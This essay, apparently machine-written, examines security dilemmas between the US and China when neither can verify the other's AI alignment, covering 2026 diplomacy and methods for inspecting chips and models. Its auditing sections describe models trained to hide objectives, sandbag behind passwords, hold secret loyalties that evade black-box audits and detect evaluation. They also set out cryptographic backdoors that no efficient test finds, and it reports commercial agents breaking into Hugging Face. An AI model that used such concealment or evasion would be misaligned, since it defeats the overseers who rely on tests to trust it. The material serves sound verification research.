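# Security dilemmas between states that cannot verify each other's AI alignment

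## The security dilemma and the AI rivalry between the United States and China

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, so fear grows even if nobody wants to attack. Scholars of international relations use the idea to explain arms races, and some wars, between governments that wanted neither. The rivalry between the United States and China over advanced artificial intelligence may be a new case. Even if each country built AI systems that did what their makers intended, neither government would have a reliable way to confirm this about the other's systems. It is an open question whether that uncertainty alone could cause rushed development, fear of attack and secrecy, and most of the ideas that bear on it are older than AI.

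### Herz, Jervis and the two conditions

John Herz, a German-born political scientist, coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz argued that when no higher authority exists to protect a group, it has to worry that others will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power. The others cannot know what the power is for. They feel less secure and, in Herz's phrase, "prepare for the worst", which gives the first group more reason to worry. This can happen even if no group is greedy. The historian Herbert Butterfield described the same predicament at about the same time and thought it lay at the root of all war, a claim Herz did not make. The usual counterexample is the Second World War, because the governments that feared Nazi Germany were right to think it was aggressive.

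Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, asked in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) why the dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others. One of his examples, the years before 1914, illustrates the mechanism. Britain imported much of its food, and its governments considered a dominant navy necessary for survival. The same ships could blockade Germany, and did once war began. In the late 1890s Germany began building its own battle fleet within easy reach of the English coast. Britain responded with more and better battleships, and Germany did the same. Historians still argue over how defensive the German naval plans were, so the case is not a pure security dilemma, but Britain would have built much the same ships even if its aims had been wholly peaceful.

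Jervis's answer depended on two conditions. One is whether attack is easier than defence. He framed this partly in terms of cost, asking whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. He also asked whether, with its existing forces, a state does better to strike or to wait. Believing that attack is easier can do as much harm as its being true. Before 1914, European strategists wrongly expected the offensive to win and planned for it.

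The other condition is whether observers can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Fortresses can't be used to invade, so a state that spends its money on them gives its neighbours some evidence of its aims. When the same weapons serve both purposes, peaceful states and aggressors buy the same things, and their neighbours can't tell them apart by watching what they buy. Jervis combined the two conditions to describe four possible worlds.

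| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive preparations look alike** | "Doubly dangerous": even peaceful states act like aggressors | The dilemma exists, but a state can often protect itself without endangering others |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | Little dilemma, though aggression may still pay | "Doubly safe" |

General-purpose AI does badly on the second condition. The same trained model can draft contracts, write software, search a network for weaknesses or sort intelligence reports, depending on the instructions and tools people give it after training. Converting a merchant shipyard to build warships takes months or years, and satellites can watch it happen, whereas switching a model to a different task can take one sentence of instructions. From outside, a data centre that serves office workers looks much like one that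 serves a cyber command.

Two events in 2026 show that labelling an AI system commercial or military reveals little about its effects. Lim and Kok report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) that in July a swarm of 700 agents belonging to OpenAI, a commercial laboratory, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Chinese business site Huxiu retold a CNN report of the second event in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a column on US-China discussions of AI. During the conflict with Iran, an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to process material on a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless.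 The Pentagon declined to comment. Had the boarding gone ahead, officials in Beijing could not have checked whether a policy or a software error had caused it.

Some critics of Jervis object that nearly all weapons serve both attack and defence, so his second condition hardly separates one case from another. Charles Glaser, another political scientist, replied that a weapon should be judged by its net effect, comparing how well attackers fare when both sides have it with how well they fare when neither does. This test has no single answer for AI. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the defender who patches them and the intruder who exploits them, and the balance depends on who finds a flaw first and how quickly patches spread. The balance is probably different for surveillance or weapons design. A government trying to judge a rival's general-purpose system would have to assess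 every use at once, so Glaser's test is less useful for AI than for tanks.

### The argument in five premises

An AI system has *alignment* if it reliably pursues what its developer or owner intends, whether or not those intentions are good for anyone else. *Verification* means confirming a claim about a rival's AI with evidence that does not depend on trusting the rival. During the Cold War, the United States could count Soviet missile silos in satellite photographs without relying on Moscow's word. Alignment is harder to verify because no photograph shows what a model will do next month under new instructions, and even developers, with full access to their own systems, can test alignment only imperfectly.

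With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Neither state can verify the other's AI: whether it is aligned, or what its owner means to do with it.
2. Being wrong about this could be ruinous. A government that trusted a dangerous system might not get a second chance to correct the mistake.
3. Each state therefore plans for the bad case, even if it thinks the bad case unlikely.
4. The precautions that follow, such as faster development, tighter secrecy and limits on what the rival can buy, look hostile to the other side, which cannot verify their purpose either.
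5. So fear grows on both sides, although both AI systems are aligned.

Most of this argument is Herz's spiral, but AI adds a second kind of uncertainty to the first premise. A missile has no aims of its own, so a Soviet planner had to guess only what American leaders would order. A planner assessing a foreign AI system also has to guess whether the system will obey. If the system were perfectly aligned, its owner would know that it would obey, but other states still wouldn't know what the owner would order.

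The third premise is the easiest to resist. It does not follow from the first two, since people and governments live with many ruinous possibilities that they cannot rule out. It also needs a rule for choosing how to act under that uncertainty, and scholars disagree about where such a rule comes from. Alexander Wendt argued in the 1990s that security dilemmas are social because governments learn to assume the worst from dealing with one another, and could in principle learn something else. If he is right, a long record of decent conduct between Washington and Beijing might undermine the third premise. Glaser answered that Jervis had meant a situation created by material facts such as geography and technology. On that view, escaping the dilemma would require a change in inspection technology, which would undermine the first premise.

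The fifth premise assumes, as a deliberate idealisation, that both states' AI systems are aligned. Nobody knows whether the systems of late 2026 are aligned, and the attack on Hugging Face is evidence that some are not. The assumption sets malfunction aside to show how much fear remains without it. If much remains, technical success in making AI obedient would not by itself calm the rivalry.

The rivalry can also be explained without a security dilemma. On what theorists call the deterrence model, conflict comes from greed, and a government that fears a greedy rival has understood that rival correctly, so more information would not reduce the fear. Some American statements fit this model better than Herz's. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown on safety grounds in a September 2026 essay, in which he also wrote, as Lim and Kok report, that a Chinese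 lead in AI would pose "grave danger". That worry is about who would hold the lead, so proof that Chinese models obey their owners would presumably not relieve it and might make it worse. Both accounts can be true of the same governments, which is one reason why evidence of hostility does not settle whether a security dilemma exists.

### How far apart the two countries are

The best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, by a margin that depends on the measure. Huxiu cites a comparison in the 2026 AI Index, an annual survey from Stanford University, that uses scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 scored 1,464. The scores follow the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of *d* points gives an expected share of wins of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). With a 39-point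 lead, Claude would be expected to win about 56 per cent of the votes between the two. Huxiu also expresses the lead as 2.7 per cent, but that percentage means very little because the zero of an Elo scale is arbitrary.

Those models date from early in the year. By September, according to the same column, seven or eight of the top twenty models in the ranking were Chinese, while American models held the first six places. Developers using OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, were sending about three times as much text to Chinese models as to American ones. That usage reflects price and availability at least as much as ability.

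Estimates of the gap in months may be more informative than votes on a chat site, because voters seldom pose problems hard enough to separate the strongest systems. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, then the best model whose weights anyone could download, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, the ability that would alarm a defence ministry soonest.

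The hardware gap is wider. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese firms could buy under licence was the H200, which Bessent described as second-tier.

All the model comparisons cover only systems that outsiders can use, but the leading laboratories hold stronger models that they have not released. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic credited an internal version of its model Claude with the core of a major result in computer science. Suppose, for illustration, that an American laboratory keeps a model six months ahead of anything it sells. A three-month American lead in public models would then really be nine months if Chinese laboratories hold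 back nothing, and still three if they hold back just as much. Officials in either capital can narrow this range through espionage or company announcements, but not from the public rankings. An advantage of this kind, whose size, purpose and alignment outsiders cannot check, is an *opaque lead*. Whether China is racing to close the gap is a separate and disputed question.

### The 2026 dialogue and incident channel

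Both governments have recognised part of the problem. In Beijing in May 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output. Beijing called the accusation groundless. CNN's report on the near-boarding of the cargo ship appeared on 18 September, and two days later Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Neither government has connected the two events; Huxiu infers a link from their dates. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry afterwards described the New York talks as the first dialogue on AI, held within the regular trade consultations.

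Xi's state visit to Washington that week produced the formal agreement. The two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the two official texts, which differ slightly. The American text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI", and it gives the date of the next exchange as "by November 2026" rather than "in November 2026". Researchers use *superintelligence* more narrowly, for AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. *China and the US agree* (Wu, 2026) describes the memorandum based on a one-page Chinese statement with few details.

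The largest gap in the agreement is the meaning of "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. A Chinese negotiator told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account tied to China's state broadcaster, that time had been short and that the specifics would wait for November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* says these might include a shared definition of major risks and rules on which incidents to report, how fast, and with what consequences for failing to report. On the US side, Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as writing that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

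Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a channel does not require strategic trust first, and could help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. That seems right, and the channel would have been useful if American forces had boarded the ship. But it addresses the fourth premise, not the first. If Washington reported that runaway commercial agents, and not its own cyber forces, had entered a Chinese network, Beijing would have only Washington's word for it. Earlier lines between the two capitals have also been unreliable. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

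It is unclear whether officials held a separate session on AI in November. The leaders met for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), in The Straits Times, reports that Bessent had said beforehand that this meeting would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to share methods for testing models. Five days after the summit, the commentator Gilad Abiri still described the next round as scheduled for November, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). The summit itself may have been the November exchange that the White House had in mind.

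Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on the principle that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major operation should start without human involvement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi speaking more broadly about guarding against security risks and keeping AI under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the military agreement will work. Even a detailed agreement would be hard to verify, because foreign observers cannot see who approved a strike.

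In the same interview, Bessent called American laboratories' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reports. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, had already told Lim and Kok that Beijing sees an American wish to widen the technology gap as the main problem in the competition.

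## What a state would have to check about a rival's AI

If the Chinese government wanted to confirm that the strongest American AI posed no danger to China, or the American government wanted the same assurance about a Chinese system, asking whether the system is aligned would not be enough. At least four claims would have to be true, and the evidence for them comes from different people and equipment.

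| Claim | Content | What outsiders can check in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Obedience** | The AI does what its owner intends | Anyone can question a public model; invited evaluators mostly get the same kind of access |
| **Restraint** | The owner's instructions to the AI, and the limits on it, spare outsiders | Anyone can read published policies; spies may learn of some secret orders |
| **Completeness** | The owner has no other, hidden system | Intelligence agencies can look for large data centres and trace chip sales |
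| **Durability** | All of this will stay true after retraining and in successor models | Very little, except by repeating the other checks |

Most research on verifying AI deals with the narrower problem of whether states are keeping an agreement with written rules. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a guide from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists three things governments would want to know if they agreed to halt or limit AI development: where the AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting systems can do. The list does not include what an owner will order a system to do. An agreement would also give inspectors rights of entry and official declarations to compare with what they find. The United States and China have no such agreement, so each has to rely on what it can learn from outside.

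### Obedience is not restraint

An AI can be fully aligned with its owner and still give another country good reason to fear it, for example if it follows its owner's instructions to search that country's power grid for weak points. The owner's restraint matters more when the AI is obedient, because an owner can't rely on an AI to carry out a planned attack if it often ignores instructions.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses the fear that the United States might use powerful AI to "trample" another country, meaning to threaten its survival. According to the paper, a rival might be unsure whether AI can give any state such a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on course to acquire it, and whether the United States would then want to trample anyone. A test showing that American models obey Americans would not resolve any of these uncertainties.

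It may not even be clear who owns a rival's AI. American companies build the leading American models, but in 2025 the Pentagon made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Foreign governments may also assume that companies and the state have closer ties than they do. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts who reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman program for the board game Go, consistently connected the company's abilities with American state power. Beijing may therefore give little weight to an American laboratory's promise about its own conduct, and Washington would presumably give no more to a promise from Alibaba.

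Outsiders can check part of the restraint claim. Some laboratories publish a specification of how their models should behave. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could, among other measures, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into these documents. Anyone could then question the public model to test whether it follows the specification. But a defence ministry may run a different version under different instructions. Examining the AI also cannot show whether a later government would keep today's limits.

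### Counting chips and data centres

Completeness looks like the easiest claim to check, because frontier AI needs a great deal of hardware. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". This is truer of models, which are files that people can copy, than of chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set the threshold for large-scale AI at thousands of advanced chips running for several months. An operation of that size needs buildings, power and cooling, and its site can be photographed by satellite, in infrared if necessary.

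Under a treaty, inspectors could also track the chips. Baker and colleagues describe a scheme in which inspectors would confirm the location and owner of a random sample of chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction. Chips sold before the scheme began would be a problem because inspectors would first have to find them.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out that a state can prove it has an ability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one is harder and may take large amounts of evidence of several kinds. Their partial remedy relies on the finite supply of chips. The more of a country's computing power inspectors can account for, the less is left for anything secret. But if a country owned a million advanced chips and inspectors accounted for 95 per cent of them, the remaining 50,000 would still be many times the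 number needed for a large-scale project.

Developers are getting better at spreading training over several smaller sites, which are harder to find from above. Harack and colleagues design their proposals on the assumption that this will soon be almost as efficient as training at one site. It is also unclear whether a model has to run at large scale to be dangerous. A state might train a system openly and then use it secretly on a modest number of machines.

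Secret projects also need people, who may reveal what they know. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors credited by the developer for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Protected channels for whistleblowers and interviews with staff need no new technology and could start sooner than checks that depend on special hardware. But a government can pick a small, loyal team, and AI is taking over much of the work that once needed a large one. Harack and colleagues expect whistleblowing to be useful for fairly open activities, such as academic research in open societies, but not for militaries or secret state projects. If they are right, whistleblowing would probably reveal more about American AI than about Chinese AI, which would make it hard to negotiate as an even exchange.

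### Matching the tested model to the model in use

Even if inspectors found every data centre and tested the model that its owner presented, the owner could then run a different one. To rule this out, Harack and colleagues propose a procedure built on *cryptographic commitments*. A commitment is a short string that a computer derives from a file. It reveals nothing about the file's contents, but nobody can later produce a different file that matches the string.

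1. Equipment in the owner's data centre issues commitments for the models, code and data in use there.
2. Later, the owner brings the actual files to a neutral data centre that both states have built and that both guard.
3. Computers there derive the strings again. If the strings match, the files are the ones to which the owner committed.
4. The inspectors' tests run on those files, and only the result leaves the building, which might be as little as "pass" or "fail".

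The weak point is the equipment that issues the commitment in the first step. A match proves that two files are identical, but it proves that the chips were running that file only if the inspectors can trust this equipment.

One candidate is *confidential computing*, a set of security features in some recent AI chips that let a program run on private data without exposing the data to anyone. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes how the participants inspected each other's code and then ran it on data that neither side had to reveal. He thinks the method could spread through the industry now, but that it might be "foolhardy" to rely on current versions if the United States or China tried hard to break them.

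Past security failures support his caution. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technologies in 2024 alone, and in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high official certification. Flaws in the hardware itself usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

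Separate devices might avoid some of these problems. Both states could agree on a simple design for taps that record traffic between chips, or for meters that record the chips' power use, and then compare the readings with the owner's declarations. Inspectors could also repeat part of the declared training to see whether they get roughly the declared result. Repeating all of it would be far too expensive, but a random sample can be enough to catch a false declaration. If a fraction *f* of the declared segments is false and inspectors repeat *k* of them, the chance of picking at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. With 300 segments repeated, the chance is about 95 per cent if 1 per cent of the segments are false, but only about 3 per cent if 0.01 per cent are false.

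That drop matters because changing a model's loyalties takes very little computing, so the methods best suited to detecting large secret projects are poorly suited to detecting such a change. In the auditing experiments described below, researchers planted hidden behaviours in a capable language model with as few as 6,000 example conversations, half of which showed the behaviour. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could check a rule covering 90 per cent of a model's training data but might not be able to check one covering all of it, because a violation could use so little computing.

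Both groups think the engineering problems can be solved. Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data-centre computing could not be verified in 2025 but could be after five years of serious effort. They thought a first set of separate devices might take only months of focused work. Baker and colleagues thought the technical methods could probably be circumvented until research made substantial progress. In April 2026, Harack still expected a robust system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

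Several imperfect checks can work well together if a cheat has to get past all of them. If one check fails 20 per cent of the time and another 5 per cent, Harack and colleagues put the chance of getting past both at 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 per cent. This assumes that the failures are independent, but a government that controls the chip supplier, the building and the staff might find one method that defeats both checks. If the checks cover different offences, a cheat needs to get past only one of them. Baker and colleagues therefore rate a whole system at roughly the strength of its weakest part.

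### Searching for hidden goals

Inspectors who had access to the right model would still have to decide whether it was safe. Work on verification mostly assumes that good tests exist, but the tests are the least reliable part of verification. Researchers measure how well the tests work by training a model to have a secret aim or habit and asking other people, or other AIs, to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used to train it, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of four teams of investigators discovered the objective. The fourth could only question the model. It had neither the training data nor the *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. One experiment with four teams can't show precisely how much access helps, but the team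 that failed had only the kind of access a foreign government would have today.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made the exercise larger and repeatable. The researchers built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With only ordinary conversation, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. This tool removed the usual division into user and assistant, and had a second AI write many varied openings for the model to continue.

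Tools that read the model's internal activity did worse than this, which seems to conflict with the lesson from the four human teams. Part of the explanation may be that the AI investigator often misread its tools or barely used them, and a more capable one might learn more from the weights. The human teams could also search the training data, which the AI investigator did not have. The best tools in *AuditBench* required control over the exact format of the model's input, which a public chat window does not offer.

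The investigator's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3 per cent of cases when they had trained models on documents describing the behaviour and used the milder of two methods to suppress confessions. The rate was 22.2 per cent when they had trained models on demonstrations and used the stronger method, and in that condition no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A government inspecting a foreign model would not know which of these situations it faced.

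A short calculation gives a rough idea of how much a clean audit result should reassure inspectors. Suppose they start by thinking the model is as likely as not to have a hidden aim. If their audit finds hidden aims with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm, the probability that an aim remains after a clean result is (1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*). At the 35.5 per cent detection rate, a clean result lowers the probability from 50 to about 39 per cent, and at the 58.0 per cent rate, to about 30 per cent. This estimate is generous to the audit because it assumes no false alarms. Every model in the experiment had a hidden aim, so the results do not measure how often the investigator would wrongly report one.

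The UK's AI Security Institute directly tested for false alarms in detecting *sandbagging*, in which a model conceals what it can do (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). One team prepared five models. Two performed badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might make them look suspicious. A second team had 160 person-hours to sort them, using transcripts, varied prompts and readings of internal activity. It accused all three honest models and missed one of the two sandbaggers, so it classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two correctly.

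The retraining results were better than this score suggests. Retraining on a single correct worked example made the sandbagging models perform at full strength. But honest models sometimes improved too, so improvement did not prove deceit. Inspectors who only wanted to know a model's real abilities could still retrain it and test it, without deciding whether anyone had hidden anything. They would need the weights or the owner's cooperation.

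*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) gives governments reason to worry that they could not detect secret instructions in a rival's AI. It tested models that secretly served a particular party under certain conditions. Auditors questioned the models in five ways and never detected the loyalty, even when they knew that they were looking for one and what activated it, but not whom the model served. An automated auditor that held longer conversations could not tell these models from normal ones either. Each technique had 30 attempts per model at each level of auditor knowledge, so the study could have missed a low success rate in any one combination, but all of them failed. Inspectors from a rival state would be somewhat better placed, since they would suspect the owner's government first, but they might still miss a loyalty to one faction, official or company.

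All these tests become weaker if the model can tell when someone is testing it. Taylor and colleagues note that leading models have already shown awareness of being evaluated and behaved differently as a result. Good behaviour in a test is therefore evidence about ordinary use only to the extent that the model can't tell the two apart. A model that Sheshadri and colleagues built illustrates how this might work. It gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, and ordinary questioning rarely revealed this. When the investigator had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

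A model's owner can also recognise a test. Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest company could identify inspectors by their questions or internet addresses and give them a different model. Testing in a neutral data centre would prevent this substitution, but the model might detect from the centre's isolation that it was being inspected.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

A mathematical result limits the hope, left open by the experiments, that better tools will eventually catch every hidden behaviour. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that a dishonest trainer can build a secret trigger into a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and that under standard assumptions no efficient test will reveal it.

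The first construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The trainer adds a hidden component to the model that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. The model answers normally unless the signature is valid, in which case it gives whatever answer the trainer wants. Valid signatures practically never occur by chance, so someone who can only question the model has no feasible way to find even one input on which it differs from a model without the hidden component. The key holder can turn almost any input into a trigger by changing it slightly.

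This method works for any model, but an inspector with the weights might notice the component that checks signatures. The second construction stays hidden even from someone who has the complete network and all its training data. It applies to some simple networks that fix part of their weights at random and train only the rest. A dishonest trainer draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern and does everything else honestly. Telling the patterned numbers from ordinary ones would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. The proof covers only particular simple kinds of network, not the large language models that worry governments, but it does show that full access is not always enough to detect tampering.

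Both constructions depend on certain computational problems staying hard to solve. Longer keys could often counter a method that was faster than today's but still slow, so an advance in code-breaking would matter only if it gave people a practical way to forge signatures or recognise the secret patterns. The certificates and commitments that tie a tested model to a running one rely on similar cryptography, so a signature-forging method that exposed a hidden trigger might also let an owner forge the inspection record.

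It may be easier to prevent a hidden trigger by watching a model's creation than to find one afterwards. In the theorem's second construction, the trainer's only dishonest act is the choice of random numbers. If the rival had supplied those numbers, or if the two states had generated them together, this trick would not work.

### How quickly assurance expires

Nuclear inspectors use *breakout time*, the time a state would need to build a weapon if it decided to cheat, to set a minimum for how often they have to visit. The concept, which Harack and colleagues mention in passing, shows why durability is so demanding for AI. A state needs months and thousands of chips to train a new frontier model, but it could very quickly retrain an existing one on a few thousand conversations with modest equipment. It could change the model's written instructions even faster. Annual visits would therefore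 provide little assurance, and inspectors would need a continuous record of which weights were running and under what instructions.

Each new model needs fresh tests because it may have abilities and habits that the old one lacked. Baker and colleagues discuss a hypothetical rule that would require tests at regular intervals of training or improvement. This would keep the evidence current, but it could not provide assurance about a model that does not yet exist.

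### Why a developer's confidence does not pass to a rival

A developer may have good reasons to trust its own system. It has the training data, earlier versions, internal test results and records of use, and can question the people who built it. Outside evaluators usually see much less. Harack writes that developers generally let them ask questions and read the answers, but not inspect the training data, algorithms or weights.

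The two countries also have unequal access to each other's models. Several leading Chinese companies let anyone download their models' weights, so American agencies can retrain those models and study their internal activity, two of the more promising methods in the British contest. The owners of the strongest American models keep the weights secret, so Chinese agencies can only query those models. However, released weights usually come without the training data, and American agencies learn nothing from them about models that a Chinese laboratory withholds.

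More access would reduce this gap but not close it, because the same evidence should persuade a rival less than it persuades the developer. A passed test is persuasive to the extent that a dangerous system would have failed it. If a developer starts out 50 per cent confident that its model is well aligned, and believes that a well-aligned model would always pass its internal tests while a badly aligned one would pass 20 per cent of the time, a pass should raise its confidence to about 83 per cent. The rival has to consider that the developer may have chosen the model, the questions and the timing to impress it. If the rival also starts at 50 per cent, but thinks a deceitful developer would get a dangerous model through 90 per cent of the time, the same pass should raise its confidence to only about 53 per cent. These figures are invented, but two honest and competent observers could differ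 in this way without either making a mistake.

In the British contest, the model-makers deliberately trained the models to deceive. Taylor and colleagues count this as a limitation, since deceptive habits that arise by accident may be easier to detect. The results may therefore be too pessimistic for a developer checking its own work. A foreign government, however, has to consider the case the contest tested, in which the trainer is trying to fool the inspectors.

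The owner could offer to show more, but close inspection exposes secrets. Even a one-word test result can reveal something. Harack and colleagues give the example of an inspector testing whether a model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, which would reveal a possible weakness in the owner's military systems. The owner would want to read each test first and refuse some of them. But an owner who reads the tests can prepare for them, and the inspectors would have no sure way of knowing whether a refusal protected a legitimate secret or concealed a violation.

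### The case for mutual inspection

Those who think verification can work mostly accept these difficulties but argue that states can design inspections around them. Harack notes that a human inspector will remember what he sees at a sensitive site, whereas both sides can check a computer program line by line to make sure it keeps only the agreed result. AI auditors may eventually be able to devise new tests in response to what they find, as a human inspector would, and their operators could erase their memory afterwards. Baker and colleagues discussed this idea in 2025 but could not say when AI would be reliable enough. The results from *AuditBench* suggest that the AI investigator used there was not reliable enough.

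An agreement could also discourage cheating without catching it immediately. Harack and colleagues suggest that owners might commit to a model's algorithm now and accept any reasonable test that inspectors devise later. Later tests might then expose a hidden ability that today's methods miss, and an owner who refused an obviously harmless test would attract suspicion. This would probably deter a government that cared about its long-term reputation, but it would do less to restrain one that expected a few months' advantage to decide the contest.

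Partial reassurance can also be useful. Patell and Guest argue that a rival unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether the United States would abuse it, may need only a modest increase in confidence to refrain from extreme action. The reassurance might also need to last only until the rival caught up or the strategic situation changed. On this view, an inspection that lowered the probability of a hidden danger from 50 to 30 per cent could be worth having. Much depends on whether governments weigh probabilities like this or respond mainly to the worst remaining possibility.

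Inspection would help most with obedience and completeness, and continuous inspection could also protect durability. Inspection would support restraint only where the limits were built into the hardware. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would run only jobs approved under agreed rules, so a promise not to do certain kinds of work would no longer depend on the owner's goodwill. Whoever controlled the approvals could also shut down another country's AI. To reduce that danger, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to consent before anyone could use that power.

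## Assuming the worst about an AI one cannot inspect

If a government considers only whether a danger is possible, it gains nothing from an inspection that makes the danger less likely. Whether two states with aligned AI must fear each other depends a good deal on whether governments reason this way. International relations scholars were already debating that question in the 1990s, about foreign governments' intentions, which nobody could inspect either.

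### Worst-case reasoning and ordinary caution

*Worst-case reasoning* means choosing policy by the most dangerous possibility that one cannot exclude, however unlikely it is. Ordinary caution also considers unlikely disasters, but weighs each by its probability. Suppose a rival's AI might do 100 units of damage, and a government could prevent it by taking a precaution that involves a loss of 2 units. A cautious government would take the precaution if it put the chance of damage above 2 per cent, while a worst-case reasoner would take it at any chance above zero, because losing 2 units is better than losing 100.

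Decision theorists call the second rule *minimax* because it picks the option whose maximum loss is smallest. Brooks, in *Dueling Realisms* (1997), suggested that this rule may underlie *neorealism*, the theory, developed mainly by the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, that states compete for security because no authority stands above them. Most scholars had assumed that neorealist states weigh possible gains and losses by their probabilities. Brooks pointed out that such a state would sometimes leave itself a little exposed if an attack was unlikely and the savings were large. In neorealism, states do this only when they misunderstand their situation.

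When the possible loss is enormous, a government that weighs the danger by its likelihood and one that assumes the worst will often choose the same policies, so heavy spending on AI or tight export controls do not reveal which kind of reasoning a government uses. Its response to reassuring evidence reveals more, because a cautious government relaxes somewhat as the danger becomes less likely, while a worst-case reasoner relaxes only when the danger is gone.

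Minimax is also a poor guide when every option could end terribly. A government that holds back on AI may fall under a rival's power, and one that hurries may lose control of its own system. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, minimax gives no reason to prefer either option, and the government has to estimate which outcome is more likely. In practice, officials who invoke the worst case have usually already decided which bad outcome to focus on.

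Brooks mentioned a second candidate, *prospect theory*, a psychological theory which holds that people weigh losses more heavily than gains and overrate rare but dramatic events. People will pay far more to cut the risk of a catastrophe from 10 per cent to zero than from 20 per cent to 10. If governments share this habit, they do respond to probabilities, but inspections that leave some doubt will reassure them less than the reduction in risk warrants.

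### The argument from unknowable intentions

Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, derived a bleak picture of world politics from five assumptions.

1. No central authority stands above states.
2. Every state has some ability to attack others.
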